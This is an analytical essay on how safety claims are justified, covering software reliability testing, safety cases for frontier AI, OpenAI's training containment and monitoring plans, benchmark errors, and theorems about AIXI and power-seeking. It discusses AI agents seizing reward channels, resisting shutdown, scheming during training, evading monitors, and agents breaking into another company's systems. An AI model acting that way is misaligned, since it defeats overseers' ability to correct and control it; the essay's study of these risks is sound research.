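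A more practical test provides very little evidence at this level. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a program fails once in a billion hours or once in a million. She runs it for a year without a failure. Either program would very probably have passed, so the Bayes factor in favour of the more reliable one is only about 1.009.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), consider an engineer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After *T* hours without failure, she should weight each rate λ in proportion to e^(−λ*T*). The program's chance of lasting another *t* hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over those weights, which is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about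 one chance in a million of lasting a billion. The engineer can justify more confidence only if she has reasons from outside the test to expect a low rate.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered several ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Testing 10,000 machines at once would still take about 34 years. They showed that fixing each bug and extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures would also require far more testing than anyone could do.

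The most promising idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails on one occasion in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in ten billion occasions. Testers could measure the failure rate of a single version in a reasonable time. But if just one in a thousand of each version's failures comes from a mistake that both teams made, the versions will fail together about once in 100 million occasions, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Finding out whether the teams share such mistakes would take roughly as much testing as the scheme was meant to avoid. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported evidence that teams do share them. They ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much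 more often than independence would predict.

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when it doesn't. Its manufacturer reused software from earlier machines that had treated patients without any known overdoses, and removed the hardware that had blocked a dangerous beam. Between 1985 and 1987 the new machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reported in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that one of the earlier machines had the same software fault that caused some of these accidents. In that machine the hardware had shut the machine down and nobody was hurt, so the software owed much of its good clinical record to the hardware.

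So if "tests have supported it" means that tests alone have established the claim, then engineers do not follow the critics' premise, which would rule out flying on modern airliners. A weaker version is reasonable: before relying on a program, people should run whatever tests are feasible and explain why the results, together with what else they know, are good enough.

### How engineers justify what they cannot test

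In many industries, engineers give this explanation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They combine test results with analysis of the design and with limits on what a fault can do, such as the hardware protection on the earlier radiotherapy machines. They may also include a machine-checked proof about part of the software.

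*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies there used to show that a design complied with specific rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people questioned whether compliance encouraged companies to look for dangers the rules didn't mention. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the outcome will be acceptable, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

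Buhl and colleagues propose the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for an imaginary chatbot:

- The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the chatbot. The developer allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt it and connect it to other software, and has to write a new case when that allowance runs out.
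- The objectives define "safe enough". The chatbot must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. Here the developer claims that the chatbot lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
- The evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities, outside attempts to misuse the system, expert advice on which abilities matter and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise them.

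By the 3/T rule, a developer who relied only on the chatbot's record would need 30 million years without a disaster to meet that objective. The sketch instead relies on tests for the abilities the chatbot would need to cause a disaster. These tests are quick, but the developer then has to argue that the list of abilities is complete. The evidence also includes expert opinion and an extrapolated trend, kinds of support that critics of AI forecasts have objected to.

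*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe. A red team looks for ways the system or its users could cause one. The team then designs simpler tasks that the system must be able to do to carry out any of these plans. The developer trains the system on those tasks. If it still cannot do them, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the plans either.

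The inference depends on three assumptions that the tests do not establish. The training must have brought out whatever ability the system has, the system must not acquire the missing ability after release, and the red team must be nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the system itself. Clymer and colleagues think the third assumption could be especially hard to justify, because a red team will probably not discover the best way of combining the system with other software.

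Once a system is capable enough to do serious harm, its developer needs a different argument. The developer could argue that control measures, such as monitoring, would stop the system even if it tried to cause harm, or that the system is trustworthy and will not try. If a system is too complex for people to judge, the developer might eventually defer to trustworthy AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen examples of these arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No example got full marks on all three.

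Buhl and colleagues report the complaint that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Engineers in dangerous industries therefore rely on a validation method that has little experimental support. Comparing companies with and without safety cases would take a very long time because disasters in these industries are rare, which is the same problem Butler and Finelli described for software.

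In a safety case, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the system is safe. This supports Karnofsky's refusal to switch on a powerful machine on the basis of an untested proof, but it gives no reason to dismiss an untested warning. A bridge inspector's suspicion of a crack deserves attention before the bridge fails. Warnings can also be wrong, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that both sides have to present evidence.

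### OpenAI's plans for training runs

The AI company Anthropic wrote in its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". It asked instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, described the debate about frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

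OpenAI extended the idea to training in September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. In it, OpenAI said that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases as a goal, an "aspirational north star", and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

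The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not the use of a finished model. They recommend monitoring that can automatically pause a training run, and repeated attempts to break out of the closed environments in which models train. Bu Shuqing writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that another member of the team has to look for holes in the safety argument and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

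The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Buhl and colleagues' definition supports him, because a safety case has to show that the developer's practices are enough, and a developer can follow every item on a list of good practices without showing that.

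By November OpenAI reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. During training it relied heavily on containment and monitoring because it could not yet fully rely on a model to behave well. It tested the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet.

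OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, would examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it in use inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Each claim is narrow enough to investigate, but the 3/T rule limits what the tests can establish. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, the upper bound on its rate of subversion is about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could stay within that bound and still misbehave 300 times a day. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the daily work, which is doubtful if the model can recognize a test.

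### Mistakes in the tests themselves

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for marking the answers. The people who write the problems and the marking method can make mistakes in either. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified to compare AI systems as programmers. For each problem, a system receives a report of a fault in a real program and tries to repair it, and the benchmark then runs tests on the changed program. OpenAI released this version in 2024 with 500 problems, after 93 software developers had helped to screen out unfair ones.

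In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. For instance, a test might require a function name that wasn't in the fault report. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. It concluded that the benchmark "mismeasures frontier coding progress" and recommended a different one.

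Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists had written and reviewed them, much as expert cryptographers had reviewed the flawed security proofs.

Flawed tests can reject correct solutions, which makes a system look less capable than it is. Leaked answers can have the opposite effect, because a system may reproduce a published solution without being able to solve similar problems. These errors will not reliably cancel out, since their sizes depend on the benchmark and on each system's training data.

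A test with some errors still provides evidence, but less of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with a certain skill passes a problem with sound tests 95% of the time, and a system without the skill passes it 5% of the time. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of the skill. Now suppose that 40% of the problems have tests so bad that any system passes half the time. On a problem picked at random, the skilled system passes 77% of the time and the unskilled one 23%, so the factor falls to about 3.3. If the system has memorised the answer, it will pass with or without the skill, so the factor is 1.

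## Theorems about advanced AI and the machines they were meant to describe

A benchmark measures a system that already exists. To study systems that do not exist yet, researchers have sometimes used formal arguments, or looser arguments that borrow from mathematics. People have used three well-known arguments of this kind to predict that advanced AI will be dangerous, and a fourth to predict that machine learning will not produce human-like intelligence.

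### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. No real computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. At each turn the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a number called a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing action *k* in a life of *m* turns. Slightly abbreviated, it is

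aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where *a* is an action, *r* is a reward and *q* is a program that might be producing everything the agent observes. The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Take every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. Weight each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
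2. For each possible future, add up the rewards from now until the last turn.
3. Average these totals using the weights, assuming that the agent will choose as well as it can at every later turn.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

Suppose that only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 if the shorter program is the true one, and the right button gives a reward of 1 if the longer one is. Otherwise they give none. With one turn remaining, AIXI presses the left button, because its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the right button's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

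The rule doesn't refer to what the reward is for. If a doctor presses a button to reward AIXI whenever it cures a patient, AIXI can get the reward by curing patients or by taking control of the button. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out when such an agent would cheat. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it.

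Let P be the probability the agent gives to such a box existing, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that uses the box can expect at least P × 1, because a working box supplies the full reward. Let *r* be the average reward it can earn without using the box if there is one. Even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world with no box, it can expect at most P*r* + (1 − P) from leaving the box alone. Using the box is therefore better once

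P > P*r* + 1 − P, which means P > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will cheat by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau considered three other ideal agents. One pursued a goal defined by its observations, one tried to predict its inputs, and one tried to learn as much as possible about its environment. They argued that the first two would also use the box. The third would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing about the outside world from faked observations.

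Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. They examined a special case in which the only possible replacement was a simple program that received no reward. There, the best reward-maximising agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to preserve its own code, because it could already fake full reward at every turn and could lose reward only by being replaced. Such an agent would have a reason to stop anyone who might alter it or switch it off, so it might not be harmless to others. Ring and Orseau called most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems.

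Hutter was less sure, and thought a robot with an AIXI brain would probably not hack its reward system, because this would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. He referred readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. The two positions are compatible, since Hutter's argument applies only to an agent that expects hacking to kill it. Hutter also listed manipulating or threatening a teacher among the robot's possible behaviours, and left open whether pure reward maximisers would be killers or friendly.

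### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

LessWrong's entry on the *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward. He returned to the example in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), his answer to Karnofsky's proposal that people build a tool instead of an agent. He described a specialist who reads a proposed design's equations, as well as the English around them, to see what the machine would do. She would notice from Hutter's rule that AIXI will try to gain control of its reward channel. She would also notice that the rule treats the agent as separate from its environment, so AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head.

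Yudkowsky thought a tool needed the same scrutiny. A programmer has to turn even a safe-sounding instruction, such as "Describe the consequences of an action to the user", into a precise criterion. For example, the tool might score well if its predictions come true and the user's problem goes away cheaply. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a LessWrong commenter, someone asks such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost.

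For Yudkowsky, then, an important use of mathematics was to find faults. Once a design was precise enough, he said, he would "show a neutral judge how that math would go wrong". This requires much less than the safety proof in Karnofsky's thought experiment, which has to rule out every disastrous consequence, because finding one is enough to reject a design. But the method works only on designs that someone has written down precisely. The developer of a neural network can write down the rule that adjusts the network during training, but this rule doesn't specify what the trained network will try to do.

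The reply also described Hutter as a rare designer who had realised, after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A LessWrong member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this and reported his answer as "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky responded that he remembered Hutter proposing a modified equation to deal with the problem, but said he might have misremembered. Hutter had written years earlier that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, which is a weaker claim. His denial does not affect Ring and Orseau's derivation, but it means that the supposed agreement of AIXI's inventor no longer makes the prediction more credible.

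### What follows for other machines

An agent whose score depends only on its inputs can raise that score by using the delusion box to alter them. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed an agent whose score depends instead on its model of the world. If such an agent is scored on whether patients are well, it gains nothing by faking their test results, because its model will still show that they are ill. The model does have to be accurate, but Hibbard pointed out that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself.

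Hibbard's design shows that intelligence alone does not lead an agent to fake its reward, but not that engineers could build the design. To do so, they would have to find whatever represents "patients" in a model the machine had learned for itself.

No one can test AIXI directly, but researchers have run programs that approximate it. Hutter reports that one program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This is some evidence that his equation can guide the design of general learning programs. But these games offered no way to tamper with the reward, so the program would have played without cheating whether or not a more capable version would cheat, which makes the Bayes factor 1 for the claim about cheating.

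Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. With an unlucky choice, AIXI starts out assigning a probability of, say, about 99% to a world that works normally while it follows some arbitrary policy but never gives any reward again once it deviates. Following the policy produces no evidence against this belief, so AIXI continues unless it expects the policy to earn less than about 1% of the maximum reward. If the policy is to get only every third answer right in a yes-or-no guessing game, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin.

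This also affects reward seizure. The arbitrary policy could be one that never touches the delusion box, in which case AIXI would leave the box alone as long as its reward from other actions stayed reasonably high. Ring and Orseau's inequality would still be correct, but AIXI would never become confident enough that the box was safe to use it.

Leike and Hutter also undermined one sense in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. Hutter had said that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. The 2015 paper proved that this is true of every policy, including doing nothing, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. The original theorem was correct but gave no reason to think AIXI intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit on a measure of intelligence, but makes the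 more careful claim that no agent earns more on average across all computable environments, given the weights AIXI uses. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

AIXI's only goal is reward. Alex Turner and his colleagues asked what agents with many different goals would have in common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard simplified world called a Markov decision process, which consists of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and it is optimal if it earns the most total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The power of a state is roughly the reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

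A hypothetical robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, where the robot has to choose one and stay for good. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. So the optimal robot avoids shutdown under three-quarters of these reward functions, although none of them rewards survival for its own sake.

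The hall also has more power than shutdown. If each ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of *n* endings is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so shutdown is worth 1/2 and the hall is worth 3/4.

The 24 assignments form what *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* calls an orbit, meaning all the rearrangements of one reward function. Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favour the option that keeps more possibilities open. The robot's world is symmetric in that swapping shutdown with any of the rooms doesn't change the structure of the choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised the figure to three-quarters in a small example. It also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man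 to die immediately.

The agent usually has to care enough about the distant future. In one of Turner's counterexamples, a short-sighted agent does best about 91% of the time by taking the path that leaves it no further choices.

### From most reward functions to a trained machine

People have used these theorems to argue that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown. That argument needs a further assumption about how reward functions are chosen, because engineers don't choose them at random. An engineer who wants a robot to accept shutdown can give shutdown the highest reward every time. The theorems would then matter mainly if she made mistakes that were spread over the possible reward functions in roughly the way the theorems count them.

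The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the robot can shut down in any of ten postures, and the modeller treats each one as a separate ending. Ten of the thirteen endings then lie behind the left door, so most reward functions favour shutdown, even though the robot itself has not changed. The modeller has to decide which differences between endings the robot's goals are likely to depend on, because this cannot be derived from the theorem.

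Trained systems are also not optimal. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli tried to allow for this by replacing optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices towards different outcomes. This covers agents that settle for a good enough result and agents that pick the best of a few random plans. If one option leads to many more outcomes than another, most settings will still direct such an agent towards the first.

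Turner later warned readers that he had framed this work wrongly. The 2021 paper treated a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it. He now thinks this is a mistake, because reward in training is a signal that changes the network, and the finished network may not be trying to get reward at all. He says the first paper made the mistake very strongly and the second less so. He has not withdrawn the theorems, and he thinks the later ones have some chance of applying to real training processes.

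In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the same inference. He asked what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. He concluded that the tendencies he did find gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

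Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argued that it may not predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. A large fortune and a senior post in government, for example, give power over different things. The idea is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the theorems are least useful for the modest systems that people can safely test.

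### Counting the goals that fit the training data

A looser argument, based on counting possible goals, is that training will probably give a system a bad goal, because many goals fit the training data and most of them are bad. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks cannot generalise, or do well on examples they did not train on.

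Suppose a network has to label 20 pictures as cats or dogs and trains on ten of them. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label the other ten. All of them fit the training data, but only one is completely correct. If training picked one of the 1,024 at random, the network would get about half of the new pictures right, which is no better than guessing.

Real networks do much better. In an experiment published in 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels. One network learned all of the labels, so it could represent many useless solutions. Yet when trained on the correct labels, it classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Training therefore does not choose at random among all the solutions that fit.

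In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument about goals with a creationist one. Creationists calculate that a working protein is very unlikely to form by chance, but evolution builds proteins by modifying earlier ones that already work. Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky's institute has always relied on a similar calculation. One piece of evidence is a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges thinks this makes sense only as a comparison between the numbers of good and possible minds. That goes too far, because someone could also think a good result extremely unlikely if she expected training to go wrong in a particular way. She would need evidence for that expectation, and the number of possible minds would not provide it.

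Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted the possible settings of a network's adjustable numbers. Far more of those settings produce simple patterns than arbitrary ones, so counting them predicts that networks will generalise. Someone who worries about bad goals can count in the same way, but has to show that many settings produce such goals.

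Joe Carlsmith had already made a weaker argument in his 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He argued that training seemed able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone could explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability at roughly 25%.

The experiments on generalisation refute the rule of giving every solution equal weight, but they don't show which goal training will find, because they test networks on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. An AI that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to say whatever its graders believe will give the same answers whenever the graders are right, so training on those answers cannot separate them. If training favours simple goals in the way AIXI favours short programs, a goal gets about a thousandth of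 the weight of one that takes ten fewer bits to specify. Nobody knows how many bits each of these two goals takes, and counting the possible goals doesn't help to find out.

### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is infeasible

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued for the opposite kind of limit in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They said they had proved that nobody can feasibly achieve human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagined an engineer who can collect examples of situations and of how people respond to them, and who can use any learning method she likes. She only has to find a program that responds as a person might noticeably more often than chance. Her method counts as feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

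The proof is a reduction, like the security proofs in cryptography. Van Rooij and colleagues started with the problem of deciding whether some short program explains a set of examples perfectly or none does much better than chance. Computer scientists believe this problem has no feasible solution. The paper argues that a feasible method for the engineer's task would also solve it. If that is right and the problem is as hard as it seems, no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI systems people build in the near future are at best "decoys" of human thought.

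The proof by van Rooij and colleagues depends on the reduction. As an illustration, they also estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation could involve about 10^270 situations, and because of this estimate Gyges treats the proof as another counting argument. The number alone would be a poor reason for thinking the task impossible, since a phone's autocorrect also chooses from a huge number of possible texts without checking them all.

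In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that the reduction relies on an unjustified assumption about which pairs of situations and responses the engineer might have to learn from. The hard problem allows for almost any pattern of examples, whereas people's behaviour has a particular structure. Similarly, nobody knows a feasible way to factor every large number, but a child can find a factor of any number that ends in 0.

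Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. It would also have to account for the biases of actual learning systems, which all find some patterns more easily than others. The networks in Zhang's experiment did well on new pictures because they had such biases.

A chatbot that has learned from text and can hold a sensible fifteen-minute conversation is not strictly a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem is about how the time needed grows as situations become more complex, and no finite set of conversations can contradict that. Van Rooij and colleagues can also reply that the chatbot is not really human-like. But if no conversation with a chatbot could count against the theorem, the theorem is little help in predicting what such systems will be unable to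 do.

### How researchers found the faults

Running code exposed only one of the faults in these four arguments, the one in the simplest counting argument. Even there, Zhang and colleagues were studying why networks generalise, and Belrose and Pope saw what results of that kind meant for predictions about AI goals. Chatbots made the intractability result look doubtful, but Guerzhoy found the unjustified assumption by reading the proof. Leike and Hutter discovered that AIXI depends on the programming language by proving further theorems, and Turner found the mistake in his own framing by rethinking what a reward does in training.

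The critics were right to suspect a gap between the mathematics and the machines, although four disputed arguments cannot show how common such gaps are. The experiments on running code that they proposed would have missed most of these gaps. For example, researchers could watch a program that approximates AIXI play Pac-Man for years without discovering that every policy is optimal in the sense Hutter had used.

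## What experiments on present systems show about future ones

Someone who watches a program play Pac-Man learns how that program behaves. The claims in dispute are about machines that nobody has built, so anyone who cites the experiment must also explain why a later machine, possibly far more capable and built differently, would behave similarly. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one system or setting holds in another. An experiment can have internal validity, meaning that the experimenter has learned something true about the system tested, even if the result applies to no other system.

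This difficulty also arises outside AI. Thébault (2016) argues in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* that almost every experiment needs a theoretical argument of this kind before it can support a general claim. In 1995, physicists cooled thin gases of alkali atoms until they formed a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier. The physicists had observed particular clouds of gas and relied on theory to conclude that other gases would do the same.

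### Hanson's rule

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson (2008) wrote of such remote subjects that "far is just the wrong place to try new things." He argued that because new theories are easy to invent, people should test them on nearby cases, where there is plenty of evidence, and apply only the ones that work there to distant cases.

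Companies had asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted them should first test them on many similar short-term questions and compare the results with those of other methods. Likewise, someone who explains the huge voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should ask where to find or make some of it nearby.

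Hanson's rule is easier to meet than the critics' demand for running code, because it applies to the concepts in an argument rather than to the machine the argument is about. A forecaster can follow it without building transformative AI, but she must show that an idea such as "training can produce the wrong goal" explains something about systems she can examine.

Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have helped anyone foresee human intelligence using only ideas that could have been tested before humans appeared. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers of the early Earth might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule can therefore rule out bad ideas and still leave no good one. A reader of Hanson's blog also objected that a short-term test may pick up a passing trend. A theory may correctly predict next year's chatbots only because the leading companies all train them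 in much the same way.

### Fluids as stand-ins for black holes

Physicists face an extreme version of the same problem. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Almost all theoretical physicists accept this, though a direct test is practically impossible because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the background radiation that fills space.

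In 1981 William Unruh suggested using fluids to study the radiation that black holes are predicted to emit. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from a loudspeaker under the drain cannot escape upwards, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for sound in such a fluid have the same form as those for a field near a black hole, and they predict similar radiation in the form of sound. Jeff Steinhauer reported in 2016 that he had detected this effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate.

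Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that experiments like this could confirm that real black holes radiate. Slightly simplified, their argument has five steps:

1. One model describes the fluid well enough under certain conditions.
2. Another model describes the black hole well enough under certain conditions.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
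4. Nobody can make the relevant observation of the black hole.
5. Experimenters can make it of the fluid, and the fluid radiates.

They conclude that the black hole radiates too. To support the comparison, they cite calculations which suggest that the effect doesn't depend on the fine structure of either system. Finding the effect in several very different materials would be further evidence of this. Thébault expects confidence to grow quickly as the number of materials increases.

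Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object to step 2. Physicists have tested the model of the fluid thoroughly, but nobody has tested whether Hawking's model describes black holes. Experiments on the fluid can confirm that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes. If we assume that it does, the radiation already follows from that assumption. Crowther and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, think the experiments can confirm something about black holes, in the same way as an ordinary argument from physical similarity.

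Pharmacologists have used this ordinary kind of argument. In the 1930s one of them noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. He correctly guessed that meperidine would be a narcotic in people.

The objection is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a physicist is 80% sure that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate, and 50% sure that the model describes black holes. If these judgements are independent, and black holes radiate only if both are correct, she should give the radiation a probability of 40%. A perfect experiment on a fluid could raise the 80% to 100%, and so the 40% to 50%. More fluid experiments could not take her higher, because they don't change how sure she is that the model describes black holes. Fluid experiments can therefore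 support the prediction for someone who doubted the derivation, but only evidence about black holes themselves can raise the 50% limit.

Unlike these physicists, AI researchers have no equations that describe both a present chatbot and a future machine, so they can't carry out step 3. But new AI systems arrive every few months, whereas nobody expects to put a black hole in a laboratory. Anyone who extrapolates from this year's AI systems to next year's can soon check the prediction.

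### Whether extrapolation needs a theorem

Two AI safety researchers disagreed on LessWrong about what could justify extrapolating from experiments on present systems to future ones. One, who was developing a mathematical theory of safe AI, held that experiments are useful but that people need theory to know what to infer from them about a new situation. The other replied that people extrapolate without theorems all the time, as when a cook makes a sandwich from ingredients in an arrangement she has never seen, or a programmer solves unfamiliar problems without proving anything about the code.

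The second researcher also brought up bridges. A regular push can make a bridge swing more and more widely, an effect called resonance, and some bridges have collapsed because of it. He suggested that before engineers understood resonance, an attempt to prove a bridge safe would either have failed or relied on an unrealistic assumption. The first researcher answered that resonance appears in the simplest equations for a swinging object. A proof that covered every force within stated limits would have ruled out this kind of collapse, even if its author had never heard of resonance, as long as the real forces stayed within those limits.

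The sandwich example shows that demanding a theorem is too strict, though it is a weak example for AI because the cook has made many sandwiches and can throw away a bad one. Theorems also rest on assumptions that they don't prove, and the SSH proofs left out the attacker that mattered. An extrapolation needs some reason to think that the cause of the observed behaviour will still operate in the new system. That reason could come from a theorem, an understanding of the mechanism, or a pattern that has survived several large changes in design.

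### What one observation is worth

We can put numbers on this. A researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that future AI systems will have a certain fault. She thinks that today's models will show the fault with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If she tests them and sees the fault, her probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18/0.46 ≈ 0.39.

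If she doesn't see it, her probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.12/0.54 ≈ 0.22.

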